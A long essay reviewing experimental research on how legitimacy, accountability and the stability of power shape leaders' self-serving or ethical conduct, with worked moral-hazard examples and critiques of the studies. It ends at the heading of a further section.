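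In the first experiment in *Leader-Follower Effects in Resource Dilemmas* (De Cremer and van Dijk, 2008), 95 students read about a leader who took either 15 or 22 units from a team bonus of 90. They were less tolerant of a leader who broke the norm if the team had elected him than if an outside authority had appointed him. People may therefore demand more of leaders they choose, but the supposedly greedy leader took slightly less than an equal share, which would have been 22.5 units for a team of one leader and three followers. The students had read that 22 was more than people usually take, which may have been enough to make it look greedy.

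The second experiment measured how much leaders took. Appointed leaders took more than followers, as leaders had in earlier studies, but elected leaders took about as much as followers. Elected leaders also felt more social responsibility than appointed leaders or followers did.

Drazen and Ozbay (2019) also measured the leaders' conduct and found that elected leaders were more likely than appointed ones to choose a policy other than the one that paid them most. When elected leaders gave something up, they tended to favour the voter over the losing candidate, while appointed leaders showed no such preference. Drazen and Ozbay interpret this as reciprocity. If they are right, leaders feel obliged to the people who consented to their power, which is less reassuring for everyone else. A mayor who feels indebted to her supporters may treat them well at the expense of the districts that voted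 against her.

Election mixes consent with deservingness, because voters presumably pick the person they think will do best, and being chosen can therefore make a leader feel competent. *Where Did Your Power Come from?* (2020), a master's thesis at Seoul National University, more directly compares people who saw their power as entrusted to them by others with people who saw it as earned through their own superior qualities. Those who saw it as entrusted reported less intention to behave unethically in two studies and cheated less in a third.

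The thesis addresses the right question, and its findings match those on elected leaders. But it is a single student project on a topic where small studies have often been misleading. A difference between the two groups could also arise because being entrusted with power restrains people, because believing in their own merit makes them less restrained, or both.

### Whether obligation explains the difference

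If elected leaders behave better because they feel obliged to, then reminding powerful people of their obligations should help even without an election. Hu, Rucker and Galinsky (2016) tested a similar idea. They distinguish beliefs about how powerful people behave from beliefs about how they should. According to PsyPost's *Expectations can minimize unethical behavior in the powerful* (2016), a press release on the research, 202 participants expected the powerful to behave less ethically than the powerless but thought the powerful should behave more ethically.

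In the next experiment, Hu and colleagues asked 222 participants to imagine having power or lacking it, and then to consider a situation such as receiving $10 too much in change at a coffee shop (an example from Live Science's *Why Power Corrupts*). Some described what they would do and others what they should do. The powerful reported more unethical intentions than the powerless when describing what they would do, but fewer when describing what they should do. A further sample gave similar results.

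It is easy to say that one should return the money, so the final experiment, which measured cheating, is more informative. In it, 182 college students rolled a die five times and reported their own totals. Higher totals earned them more entries in a draw for a $50 gift card. Powerful participants who had thought about how the powerful do behave cheated significantly more than those who had thought about how the powerful should behave.

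The results suggest that telling new managers that power corrupts could make them behave worse, at least if they hear it as a description of what managers normally do. But Hu and colleagues did not vary legitimacy or test people who hold power for long periods, and a reminder given minutes before a die roll may not affect how someone behaves in their third year in office.

The third experiment by De Cremer and van Dijk (2008) comes closer to connecting the two. When they primed participants with the idea of social responsibility, appointed leaders took no more than elected ones. Leaders may therefore hold back because they feel obliged to, and election may be one way of creating that obligation. Lamprinakos, describing experiments he and his colleagues published in 2024, gives a more general account in which power strengthens whatever thoughts people already have about behaving ethically,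 and so can raise or lower cheating. But no single experiment has shown both that being chosen by a group makes a leader feel obliged and that this feeling leads to more honest conduct. Priming effects have also been hard to replicate in this field, so this support is fairly weak.

The present evidence suggests that consent is more likely than deservingness to improve how leaders behave. In the laboratory, elected leaders took less for themselves, even in settings where fear of losing the next election was not the obvious explanation. Leaders who felt they deserved their position tended to take more. Deservingness may still have a benefit that doesn't show up in how much leaders take from a shared fund. The students in Granada who owed their position to favouritism were more likely to pick a weak assistant, and a leader confident of his merits might not feel the need to do so.

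Outside the laboratory, the two kinds of legitimacy usually occur together. A mayor who wins by a landslide can see the result as a sign of the town's trust or as proof of her own talent, and the Seoul thesis suggests that she would behave worse if she saw it as proof of her talent. Her view could easily change over several terms, even if she kept winning every election.

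## Accountability for decisions and accountability for results

A town can ask its mayor to explain what she does in office, however she came to hold it. Accountability may be the most promising of the three conditions, since the laboratory evidence for it is more consistent than the evidence for legitimacy. But much depends on whether the mayor has to explain her decisions, such as why she chose a particular contractor, or only has to answer for bad results, such as a bridge collapse.

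### The parts of accountability

In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock define accountability as the expectation of having to justify oneself. This expectation can change behaviour even if nobody ever asks for a justification, but a working system of accountability needs more than the expectation alone.

Suppose the mayor gives the bridge contract to her cousin's firm. For her to be accountable, she must answer to someone, such as the town council. The councillors need information, including the rival bids, and must be able to question her about why she passed over a cheaper bid and judge whether her reasons are good enough. They must also be able to impose a sanction, such as cancelling the contract or removing her from office.

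If a clerk only sits in on an official's meetings, the official is observed but does not have to give anyone reasons for her decisions. Lerner and Tetlock separate the effects of another person's presence, being identifiable, expecting an evaluation and having to give reasons. Observation can affect conduct even when no reasons are required. The dictators in the experiments by Hoffman and colleagues kept more money when nobody could find out what they had done, although nobody would have asked them to explain their choice either way.

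Transparency supplies only information. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, describe earlier evidence that it can backfire because advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may feel morally free to pursue their own interests, presumably because they have warned the client. Church and Kuang therefore tested whether other safeguards, including sanctions, could counteract this effect. Information alone may also be insufficient in public services. *Social Accountability* (2015), a review of citizen monitoring of officials, found mixed results for narrow, tactical projects and more promising ones for strategies that combined "voice" with "teeth", meaning the state's capacity to respond to citizens.

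Punishment can also occur without accountability. If the council sacks every mayor whose bridges run over budget and never asks why, a mayor has an incentive to save money but no chance to explain that the riverbed was softer than anyone knew. A legal limit on spending would also constrain her without requiring her to explain anything. Lindberg (2013) argues more generally that accountability is only one of many ways to constrain the misuse of power.

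The effect of accountability also depends on who judges the power-holder. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish a delegation model, in which power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, from a participation model, in which they answer to those whom their power affects. A factory manager answers to the owners under the first model and to the people living next door under the second. If the owners accept smoke that makes the neighbours ill, accountability to the owners could make the manager more diligent in running the factory and still leave the neighbours worse off.

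### When having to explain oneself improves judgement

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, is more interested in how people reached their decision than in any particular result, knows the subject reasonably well, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

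These conditions are demanding, and people respond differently when some of them are missing. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), an experiment the review drew on, tested a model with three responses, which can be illustrated by a civil servant who must advise a minister on a new bypass. If she knows that the minister wants the road, the easiest course is to recommend it. If she does not know his view, she has to anticipate objections from several directions, a response known in the model as pre-emptive self-criticism. If she has already recommended the road in public, she will put most of her effort into defending that recommendation.

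Only the second response improves her advice. In the interview with Beck, Tetlock says that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement and choice. He adds that accountability helps only if people respect the audience and do not feel pressure to justify what they have said or done before.

However, improving judgement is different from preventing abuse. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* cites the political scientist Mark Bovens, who distinguishes three purposes of accountability: giving people control over their rulers, preventing abuses of power and improving performance. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions mostly concern improving performance, and thinking more self-critically may only make an embezzler more careful.

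An audience with known views may work well for preventing plain abuse. If a treasurer knows that the auditors oppose theft and conforms to their view, this does no harm. Conformity is more harmful when honest people could disagree about what to do, or when the audience wants something bad.

### A worked example of moral hazard

Moral hazard arises when a decision-maker gains from risks whose losses fall on others. It can occur without anyone breaking a rule. Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan, in *Perilous and Unaccountable*, point out that the people exposed to the risk have sometimes agreed to the arrangement, as when investors sign a contract with a fund manager. A supervisor who looks only for broken rules may therefore find nothing wrong.

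Suppose a manager can put a client's money into a safe option that earns 4 for certain, or into a gamble that wins or loses 30 with equal odds. The client pays him 10% of any gain and charges him nothing for a loss. He expects 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 from the safe option and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from the gamble, so he prefers the gamble. After paying him, the client makes 3.6 from the safe option. With the gamble, the client gains 27 half the time and loses 30 the other half, an average loss of 1.5. On average, the gamble only transfers that 1.5 from the client to the manager.

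Outcome accountability would make the manager answer for how the investment turned out, while procedural accountability would make him justify how he chose it. Suppose he faces a penalty of 3 for losing money under the first, and the same penalty for failing to give a good reason under the second. The difference is easier to see with a second gamble that wins 30 or loses only 10. A client who can bear the risk would want him to take it.

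| Average result | Safe option | Bad gamble (+30 or −30) | Good gamble (+30 or −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client, after the manager's fee | 3.6 | −1.5 | 8.5 |
| Manager, no accountability | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Manager, outcome accountability | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager, procedural accountability | 0.4 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Either kind of accountability makes the bad gamble less attractive to the manager than the safe option. Outcome accountability also deters him from the good gamble, because the penalty is the same whether he loses 10 or 30. A penalty proportional to the loss would fix this. If he had to cover 10% of any loss, the bad gamble would be worth 0 to him and the good one 1. But a manager who loses an enormous sum can rarely repay a tenth of it.

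Outcome accountability can even encourage the bad gamble. If the client dismisses any manager who earns less than 10 in a year, the safe option always leads to dismissal, while the gamble does so only half the time. Judging managers by results can also reward luck. Of 80 managers who take the bad gamble three years running, about ten will win every time and gain a total of 90, compared with 12 for a cautious colleague, so a client who looks only at results will hire one of the ten.

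Seeing how the manager works may not be enough to prevent this mistake. In an experiment reported in *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), luck affected people's judgements of how much effort others had made, even though they could observe that effort perfectly. Independent third parties did no better, and judges who could control what they learned about luck did not avoid the information that biased them. It would therefore be best to hear the manager's reasons before anyone knows the result.

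Procedural accountability also has a weakness, because it depends on the judge being able to tell a bad gamble from a good one. The last row of the table assumes that the judge always can. If the judge caught only one bad gamble in three, the expected penalty would fall from 3 to 1. The manager would then expect 0.5 from the bad gamble and would again prefer it to the safe option.

### Power and self-serving decisions

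Pitesa and Thau (2013) tested whether power and accountability jointly determine how self-serving people's decisions are under moral hazard. In three studies with different tasks, samples and manipulations of power and accountability, participants invested other people's money. Power made participants more self-serving only when they did not have to account for their decision-making procedure. Participants who had to account for their procedure also made fewer self-serving decisions.

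These results suggest that procedural accountability both reduces harm overall and moderates the effect of power. Because the studies used different methods, a fluke is less likely than in a single experiment. But the same two researchers conducted all three studies, and all three concern finance, where someone judging a decision can often compare it with a safer alternative. That comparison would be harder to make for a prime minister's decision to go to war.

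*Leader power and self-serving behavior*, by Rus, van Knippenberg and Wisse (2012), reports similar results, but its studies compared people who had to account for themselves with people who did not. Pitesa and Thau add that the kind of accountability matters.

Power-holders may also respond to judgement that carries no formal sanction. Oc, Bashshur and Moore (2015) used a dictator game in which a person with power divided resources over several rounds and heard what the recipients thought. Power-holders restrained their selfishness over time when recipients candidly said whether an allocation was fair, but became more selfish from round to round when recipients praised every allocation.

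This is encouraging, because subordinates can often speak even when they cannot punish. But the effect depends on candour, and in a real workplace the person who complains about the boss may suffer for it. *On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023), a broad review of the field, argues that subordinates' praise reinforces powerful people's sense of superiority, while few people dare to challenge them for fear of retaliation. If this is right, powerful people tend to lose the candid feedback that would restrain them.

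Some power-holders need more restraint than others. Brady and colleagues compare dominance, in which others yield rank out of fear, with prestige, in which others freely grant rank to someone whose skills they value. They asked 210 American financial professionals to make five investment decisions for clients. In one decision, the safe choice earned the client $3,000 and the professional $450. The risky choice gave a 50% chance of earning the client $4,500 and the professional $1,130, and otherwise earned them nothing. This reduced the client's expected return by a quarter, to $2,250, and raised the professional's to $565.

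Each additional point on a seven-point dominance scale was associated with roughly 50% higher odds of taking such gambles with the client's money. Prestige had no statistically significant association with gambling, but its estimated coefficient was also positive and more than half as large as the one for dominance. The study therefore provides no evidence that prestigious people protect their clients. All the participants had full authority over the investments, so the results show differences among powerful people, not the effect of power.

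Brady and colleagues think that dominant people care more about results than about how they achieve them. In a sample of 369 business students who imagined evaluating their employees as chief executives, those who scored higher on dominance had a slightly stronger preference for holding employees accountable for outcomes. A dominant boss may therefore pass this attitude on to subordinates by rewarding them for results and asking few questions about their methods.

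Another of the 13 studies varied accountability directly. One of the researchers wrote in an account for Bocconi University that moral hazard among dominant people fell significantly when they were held accountable for the ethics of their decisions instead of the outcomes. This supports the general idea, but asking people about ethics also prompts them to think about ethics. Hu and colleagues found that powerful people cheated less after merely thinking about how the powerful should behave, so a reminder could explain part of the effect.

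### Better motives or better appearances

Having to explain a decision usually makes it visible, and visibility may account for some of the improvement. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 experimental effects of power on acts such as helping, donating and cooperating. "State power" here means a temporary feeling of power, not government power. Their three-level meta-analysis allows for several effects coming from the same study.

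The results depended heavily on whether others could see the act. In the table, g is the difference between the high-power and low-power groups in standard deviations, and a positive value means the high-power group was more prosocial.

| Visibility of the act | g | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 | 10 |
| Not visible | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 | 13 |
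| Not specified | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 | 83 |

Powerful people tended to help less in private, although the interval just includes zero. If power improved people's motives, the powerful should have helped more in private as well as in public. The obvious interpretation is that power makes people care more about having a good reputation, or makes them better able to earn one, without making them kinder. Approach-inhibition theory is consistent with this, since admiration is a reward.

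The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because the ten visible effects come from only four sources. Two of these report the same group sizes and the same percentages of women, and may well describe the same experiments. But all ten effects are positive, so double counting probably did not create the result.

The private effects have a more serious problem. For five of the 13, the listed effect is negative but its interval lies wholly or mostly above zero. Perhaps someone corrected the signs of these effects but not their intervals. If the intervals are right and the signs are wrong, a simple average of the 13 effects would change from about −0.4 to about +0.1, and powerful people would no longer appear to help less in private.

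Power also went with more prosocial behaviour when the appeal was to self-interest (g = 0.72, 11 effects), but not when it was to altruism (g = −0.07, 6 effects). Five of the ten effects for visible behaviour also involved appeals to self-interest, so it is hard to separate the effect of being seen from that of getting something in return.

One study in the set, by Dong and Bavik, varied both whether people responded in public or in private and whether the appeal was to self-interest or to altruism. In public, powerful people reported more altruism than powerless people under both the self-interest appeal (a difference of 0.70) and the altruism appeal (1.04). In private, they reported more under the self-interest appeal (1.18) but not under the altruism appeal (−0.16). The powerful people seem to have responded to any benefit on offer, including approval, but each group had only about 20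 people, so this is only weak evidence.

People who receive help may not care about the motive. A patient in a new hospital ward is no worse off because the donor wanted his name over the door. The motive matters more for how the donor acts when nobody is watching. If accountability improves only appearances, it will restrain powerful people where their judges can see them, and they may move their self-dealing elsewhere.

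### Rehearsed reasons, flattered audiences and captured judges

Procedural accountability stops the fund manager from taking gambles for which he has no plausible reason. One weakness is that people can rehearse their justifications. The fund manager will soon learn which reasons the client accepts, and he can write them down before every gamble.

The manager may find it easy to invent a plausible reason. The bad gamble has a 50% chance of success, but he only has to claim he thought it was 60% to make the gamble look better for the client than the safe option. The client would need to see about 150 such gambles to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence. A single result is weak evidence of whether a decision was sound, but a long record can show whether the manager's stated odds were honest. Procedural accountability therefore works better if someone keeps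 his explanations and later compares them with the results.

Procedural accountability can also be unpleasant for the people subject to it. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of experiments, notes that research has emphasised its benefits, but argues that the experiments overlook what a form of accountability signals about the relationship between evaluators and employees. People who must justify every step may reasonably conclude that nobody trusts them. That is a good reason to spare a junior nurse some paperwork, but a weaker reason to spare someone who controls other people's savings, because the procedures there are meant to avoid relying on trust.

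A second objection is that power-holders can tell their audience what it wants to hear, as officials do when they pander to voters. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability can lead managers to emphasise information that is acceptable to the people they answer to, even when other information is more accurate. In an advertising agency, for example, researchers may defend their choices with numbers and the creative department with intuition, because that is what their respective bosses like.

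Lerner and Tetlock would make the powerful accountable to an audience whose views are unknown. That is easy to arrange for a student who has never met the experimenter, but much harder for a chief executive who has known the directors for ten years. A panel of people with conflicting interests might work nearly as well, since no single answer would please them all. But the panel would take longer to decide anything, and an executive could still tell each member a different story in private.

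The most serious objection is that powerful people can choose their judges or win them over. Tobore argues that they move in the same circles, and that these relationships encourage them to favour and protect one another and to bypass due process. He is not very critical of his sources (he repeats the claim that expansive postures change people's hormones, which a larger replication failed to support), but this argument does not depend on laboratory findings. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive have an obvious reason to go easy on him, and an auditor has a similar reason to go easy on an AI developer that selects and pays it.

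Experiments on accountability largely avoid this problem. A participant who plays the boss for an hour has power over a partner, but the experimenter writes the rules, asks the questions and hands out the money. The participant cannot dismiss the experimenter or offer her a job. The experiments therefore show how people behave when they answer to someone more powerful, whereas the most powerful people outside the laboratory have no such person to answer to.

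The usual way to make judges harder to capture is to have someone other than the power-holder appoint several of them, so that the power-holder would have to win them all over. This does not help when judges are independent but mistaken, as Brownback and Kuhn's third parties were, and it works only while the arrangement lasts. For example, a rule that a town's council must choose the auditor will not protect anyone for long if the mayor can rewrite it.

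## Unstable power and self-protective leaders

A mayor who can rewrite the rule on who audits her is secure but barely accountable. One remedy is to make her easier to remove, but people who expect to lose power may use it mainly to defend themselves, and several experiments suggest that some leaders do. In other experiments, people cheated more when their power was secure. These results conflict less than they appear to, because people can be insecure in different ways, and the same fear may lead to sabotage in one situation and honesty in another.

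### Four kinds of instability

A restaurant's head chef could lose her job in at least four ways. A gifted deputy could replace her. The owner may plan to dismiss her if sales fall. The job may go to somebody new each month by lottery. Or the cooks may have begun to doubt that they need a head chef at all, which puts the position itself at risk.

A head chef who fears that her deputy will replace her can protect herself by making him look worse, even if the food suffers. If keeping her job depends on the restaurant's takings, she needs his best work. If it depends on a lottery, she can do nothing to protect it. If the cooks doubt the kitchen's whole hierarchy, she might try to win them over or to frighten them, and it is hard to predict which.

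Researchers tend to call all of these unstable power. Many tell participants that roles may change depending on performance, which could make a leader worry about the group's results, a subordinate outperforming her, or both. Yue, Sun and colleagues (*Dynamic experience of power*, 2025) review studies of power that rises and falls, and report both good and bad effects. They think the effect depends on how people interpret the stress, and ask researchers to define and measure changes in power more clearly.

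### How insecure leaders treat talented subordinates

In *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) ran five experiments on leaders who had to choose between helping their group and protecting their own position. They measured dominance motivation, the desire for authority over other people, with statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going". They also measured prestige motivation, the desire for respect and admiration.

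In the design that Maner and Case (2016) describe in *Dominance and Prestige*, each leader could direct the group's work, evaluate the other members and decide how to reward them. Leaders with stable power kept their role whatever happened. The experimenters told leaders with unstable power that roles might change depending on how everybody performed, but did not say how, or who would decide. In a third condition, all members had equal authority and split the payment evenly.

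In two of the experiments, the experimenter mentioned in passing that one member was especially good at the task. Insecure leaders high in dominance motivation tended to sideline that person, whereas a leader who cared only about the result would have made full use of them. Some had the skilled member time less able people as they built a puzzle. Others, who had to send one person away, dismissed the skilled member and kept an inept one. In another experiment, such leaders held back most of the best clues from their group. Leaders low in dominance motivation did none of this, and neither did dominance-motivated leaders whose position was safe.

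Two years later, in *On keeping your enemies close*, Mead and Maner reported three experiments on how leaders monitor a possible rival. In one, participants learned that the group would do better if they and a skilled subordinate worked in separate rooms. Insecure leaders high in dominance motivation chose to share a room anyway. In another, such leaders placed their seat about 5 inches from the subordinate's, compared with about 25 inches in groups without a leader. The more they worried about being outperformed, the closer they sat. That experiment had no secure leaders, so leadership alone could explain the difference. But secure leaders in the other two experiments did not seek out the skilled subordinate, which makes insecurity the likelier explanation.

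Maner and Case later studied whether leaders also keep talented subordinates away from everyone else, in four experiments published in 2014. In two more experiments, they studied whether leaders give these subordinates unsuitable work. The table shows what insecure leaders high in dominance motivation tended to do.

| What the leader could have done | What these leaders tended to do |
|---|---|
| Let all members exchange messages freely | Limit the skilled member's messages |
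| Put everyone in one room | Put the skilled member in a room alone |
| Let members get to know one another | Restrict conversation to the task |
| Pair the skilled member with someone similar | Choose a partner with a clashing personality |
| Give a gifted literature student a verbal task | Give that student a difficult maths task |
| Give an analytical person analytical work | Give that person creative work |

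Some of these choices were plainly bad for the group. Leaders had heard, for example, that working in one room would improve performance and that people do best in roles that match their skills. Secure leaders did not make the same choices. In several experiments, insecure leaders left less talented subordinates alone, which suggests that they were protecting themselves rather than being unpleasant to everyone. The Granada students who owed their position to favouritism may have had the same motive when they more often picked the weaker assistant.

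The sabotage disappeared when Maner and Mead told participants that their group was competing against another. The simplest explanation is that sabotage could now make the leader's group lose to its rival, but leaders high in dominance motivation also saw a top performer as less of a threat when there was a rival group to beat.

That may benefit the talented member without benefiting the group. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* describes how people in small-scale societies have restrained leaders through ridicule, disobedience, desertion and assassination. It adds that groups tolerate dominant leaders more readily when competing with other groups. A leader with an external enemy might therefore treat capable subordinates better while facing fewer limits on his other conduct.

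These experiments suggest that insecurity can make leaders behave worse, but mainly those who want to dominate others. Psychologists can assign instability at random, but they can only measure the desire to dominate. The pattern appeared across many different decisions, which strengthens the evidence, although the same small group of researchers ran all the experiments. People who want to dominate are probably more common among those who seek office than among students who take part in studies, so the effect could be more important outside the laboratory.

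By contrast, leaders high in prestige motivation generally gave talented subordinates more freedom and influence, even at some risk to their own position. This finding needs more caution, because the two motives correlated at between 0.30 and 0.65 across the studies, and the analysis estimated each motive's effect while holding the other constant. Many leaders want both obedience and admiration, and neither description fits them. Emily Stone also reports in *Why Bad Bosses Sabotage Their Teams* that Maner told her he had preliminary evidence of prestige-seeking leaders undermining their group to keep their subordinates' admiration.

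Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power does. Their experiments can't establish this, because they mostly gave leaders opportunities to hold back a rival, which a secure leader has no reason to do. A fair comparison would also let leaders do something that benefits them without making their position safer, such as stealing.

### Fear of loss and everyday mistreatment

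Insecure leaders may also mistreat people who are not obvious rivals. In an earlier experiment, Georgesen and Harris (2006), in *Holding onto power*, randomly assigned 242 participants to be bosses or employees and varied the threat to the bosses' position. Prislin (2011), in *New majorities abuse of power*, cites the experiment as evidence that powerful people under threat become aggressive towards subordinates. If the roles were split evenly, only about 121 participants were bosses, and the threat conditions divided them further.

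Prislin's explanation is that people who get what they want without feeling in control of it become insecure, and then try to restore control, sometimes through aggression. This differs from protecting a position. A chef who screams at a dishwasher may feel more in control for a moment, but she has not made her job any safer, and she may have given the owner a reason to replace her. (A threat to a leader's self-regard, as opposed to her job, may have effects of its own.)

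People with unstable power also seem to trust others less, because they worry about losing that power. Mooijman, van Dijk and colleagues (2019), in *Leader power, power stability, and interpersonal trust*, found this in three experiments and a field study, across different samples, ways of creating power and measures of trust. This makes the finding more robust than most in the field. It may also help to explain why du Plessis, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Relative power and interpersonal trust*, call earlier research on power and trust inconclusive. If researchers mixed secure and insecure leaders, their results would vary with the proportion of each.

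In *Macht en leiderschap* ("Power and leadership"), an overview of dissertation research, Feenstra, Stoker and Walter (2022) report that leaders who think they may lose power feel more stress and trust their employees less. They are therefore less willing to delegate important tasks or involve employees in critical decisions. The effect was stronger among leaders with a high social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. Such distrust is not misconduct, and it may be accurate. A chef whose deputy is trying to take her job has good reason to trust him less, but her distrust becomes harmful when she also stops listening to everyone else.

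Rice Business' *Unstable Leaders Mistrust Coworkers*, a summary for managers of research by Mooijman and colleagues, warns against emphasising senior managers' job insecurity through winner-take-all performance targets. That seems sensible if the targets set managers against one another. But it isn't a reason for a board to stop judging managers by results, since a manager can also respond to a target by getting more out of talented people.

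*Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it* (Wisse, Rus and colleagues, 2019) combined two field studies of leaders and their subordinates with a scenario experiment. Leaders who feared losing power behaved in a more self-serving way, especially in competitive organisations. This does not contradict the finding about rival groups, because leaders may see a talented colleague as an ally when competing with another firm but as a threat when competing within their own.

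In the field studies, however, cause and effect could run the other way. A manager who has been taking credit for his team's work has good reason to fear losing his position. The scenario experiment avoids this problem but shows only how people respond to an imagined situation.

### Secure power and dishonesty

*Built on Stone or Sand* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2017) reports four studies in which security had the opposite effect. Powerful people behaved less ethically than powerless people when power was stable, but not when it was unstable. Kim, Shin and Lee had predicted this from approach-inhibition theory, since the possibility of losing power is a threat.

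Their explanation is that stable power makes people more comfortable with risk. In their data, attitude to risk statistically accounted for the greater dishonesty of the powerful when power was stable. That makes sense if dishonesty could get someone caught. But the evidence is a correlation between risk attitude and misconduct, and people who have already decided to cheat may also describe themselves as more willing to take risks.

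The paper's title implies that insecure power-holders behave well. But as in the experiments on illegitimate power, the gap between powerful and powerless people could also have closed because the powerless saw a chance to rise and behaved worse.

Kim, Shin and Lee also point out that earlier researchers had generally assumed that power was stable. If participants assumed so too, some effects that psychologists attribute to power in general may be specific to secure power. The usual laboratory boss, who gets the role at random and keeps it for the whole session, would then hold a position that is both undeserved and safe. Few managers outside the laboratory hold such a position.

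Two Chinese experiments further support this view. Liu, Zheng and Dou (2022), in *Analysis of the Reverse Impact upon Power Effect*, made some participants "distributors" of money and others "recipients". In the first experiment, participants chose between a cautious gambling strategy, with small gains and losses, and a risky one, with large gains and losses. Distributors took more risks than recipients when nobody mentioned a change of roles, but fewer when participants heard that their performance in the gambling task would affect their role.

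The second experiment measured how much money people sought for themselves over two rounds. Roles were fixed in the first round, and distributors were more self-interested than recipients. Before the second round, participants learned that a distributor who performed badly would swap places with the recipient. Recipients were more self-interested than distributors in that round.

The desire for power had an unexpected effect in this experiment. Among insecure distributors, those who most wanted power allotted themselves less money than those who cared about it less. Among insecure recipients, those who most wanted power asked for more. The distributors' restraint contrasts with the experiments by Maner and Mead, where a similar desire was associated with sabotage.

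The second experiment is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues ran the stable round first for everyone. Distributors who had just taken a large share may have felt they should even things out, and recipients who had just received a small one may have wanted to make up for it. Both reactions could occur without any threat of demotion. The first experiment does not have this problem, but it measured risk-taking rather than selfishness.

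It is also unclear what distributors took "performing badly" to mean. If it included dividing the money unfairly, the threat of demotion resembled accountability, and distributors may have shown restraint because they expected someone to judge them. A distributor who expected demotion for losing money would have had no such reason to be fair.

### Contradictory results on risk

Approach-inhibition theory predicts that insecure leaders will be cautious, and two experiments from 2007 by Maner and three colleagues partly confirm this. In the first, participants could bet some or all of the $5 they had earned on how well they would do in a task. They tripled the amount they bet if they succeeded and lost it if they failed. Participants low in dominance and prestige motivation bet more when they were leaders than when everyone was equal, while those high in these motives bet less. The experimenters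 had not said whether the leaders could lose their role.

The second experiment varied this with a task in which participants inflate a virtual balloon for money and lose their winnings if it bursts. Insecure leaders high in both motives became especially cautious, while secure leaders took relatively large risks whatever their motives. Here even people who mainly wanted admiration became defensive, perhaps because caution did not require them to harm anyone.

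In four studies, Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011), in *Something to lose and nothing to gain*, found that powerful people took more risks than powerless people when power was unstable, and fewer when it was stable. Liu and colleagues found the reverse in both situations, so the findings conflict on the direction of the effect.

Jordan and colleagues explain their results through stress. On their account, powerful people feel stress when they may lose their position, and powerless people feel it when they have no hope of improving theirs. This stress makes both groups more willing to take risks.

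Differences between the samples could explain part of the disagreement. Maner's team observed caution mainly among people who cared about rank. A sample with fewer such people might be bolder on average, although this would hardly explain why the results for stable power also conflict. The gamble may also have meant different things across the studies. A leader likely to keep her job if nothing goes wrong should avoid risks, while one likely to lose it unless something goes very well may need to take them.

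### Acts that protect a position and acts that endanger it

Insecurity may encourage acts that protect a position and discourage acts that endanger it, which would reconcile most of this evidence. Suppose the head chef values keeping her job at 100 and taking wine home at 5. Putting her gifted deputy on vegetable-peeling leaves her 5 worse off, because the food suffers and her bonus shrinks. If her conduct affects her chances of staying, taking the wine raises the probability that she loses her job by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 10. Sidelining the deputy lowers that probability by ten points, an expected gain of 10.

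| | Secure job | Insecure job, conduct affects the outcome | Insecure job, a lottery decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the wine | +5 | −5 | +5 |
| Sidelining the deputy | −5 | +5 | −5 |

In general, an act is worth doing if *b* − *V*Δ*p* is greater than zero, where *b* is the immediate benefit, *V* is the value of keeping the position, and Δ*p* is how much the act raises the probability of losing it. The secure chef steals the wine and leaves her deputy alone. The insecure chef sidelines her deputy but doesn't steal. If a lottery decides whether she keeps her job, she behaves like the secure chef.

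So a leader's conduct depends on how much she can change the danger of losing power, not on how great it is. This is too simple if she is certain to lose power next week whatever she does, because she then has little future in the job to protect, which could make theft more tempting.

The idea that insecure leaders protect themselves explains why the experiments on stability seem to disagree. Maner and his colleagues mainly gave leaders chances to weaken a rival, and insecure leaders took them. If the misconduct that Kim, Shin and Lee studied could get a person into trouble, as their explanation implies, insecure people had good reason to avoid it.

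It also predicts that people who value power highly will respond more strongly to insecurity, whether by behaving better or worse. The results on motives fit this well. People with a stronger desire for dominance sabotaged more in the experiments by Maner and Mead, while distributors with a stronger desire for power were less greedy in the Chinese study. The Chinese result would be hard to explain if power-hungry people always behaved worse under threat.

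Self-protection explains other findings less well. If threatened bosses are aggressive towards subordinates who could not replace them, the aggression does not protect their position, and Prislin's explanation about control seems better. Self-protection also does not easily explain the self-serving leaders in the studies by Wisse and colleagues. Claiming more than one's share usually makes a position less safe, so frightened leaders should do it less. Perhaps these leaders expected to lose power anyway and took what they could, but the studies do not establish that.

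The risk-taking that Jordan and colleagues observed is even harder for the theory to explain. Saying that their insecure participants gambled because only a large win would save them would let the theory explain both boldness and caution. The theory makes a prediction only if the researcher establishes beforehand which choice protects the position. Stress could also make people gamble when it does nothing for their security, or even harms it.

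An experiment could separate these explanations by letting every leader sideline a talented subordinate, at some cost to the leader's own pay, and privately claim more money than they were due. One group of leaders would have secure positions. Three other groups would face roughly the same chance of losing theirs, each for a different reason: a subordinate outperforming them, an inspector catching them in a false claim, or a random draw.

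Leaders in all three of those groups are insecure, but only two of the groups can do anything about it. If leaders are protecting their positions, those who fear a subordinate should sideline talented people more often, and those who fear the inspector should cheat less. Leaders facing the random draw should behave like secure ones. The study would need about 150 leaders in each group, or 600 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 40% to 25%. The researchers should also let powerless participants make false claims, to find out whether insecurity changes the effect of power or simply makes everyone more careful.

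The random draw would be the most informative condition. If stress or a general sense of threat drives the behaviour, leaders facing the draw should be no calmer than the others, and their conduct should change too. If they start sidelining talented subordinates when doing so cannot save their jobs, then insecurity does harm even where leaders have nothing to gain from the behaviour.

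## Power held by people who feel incompetent or disrespected

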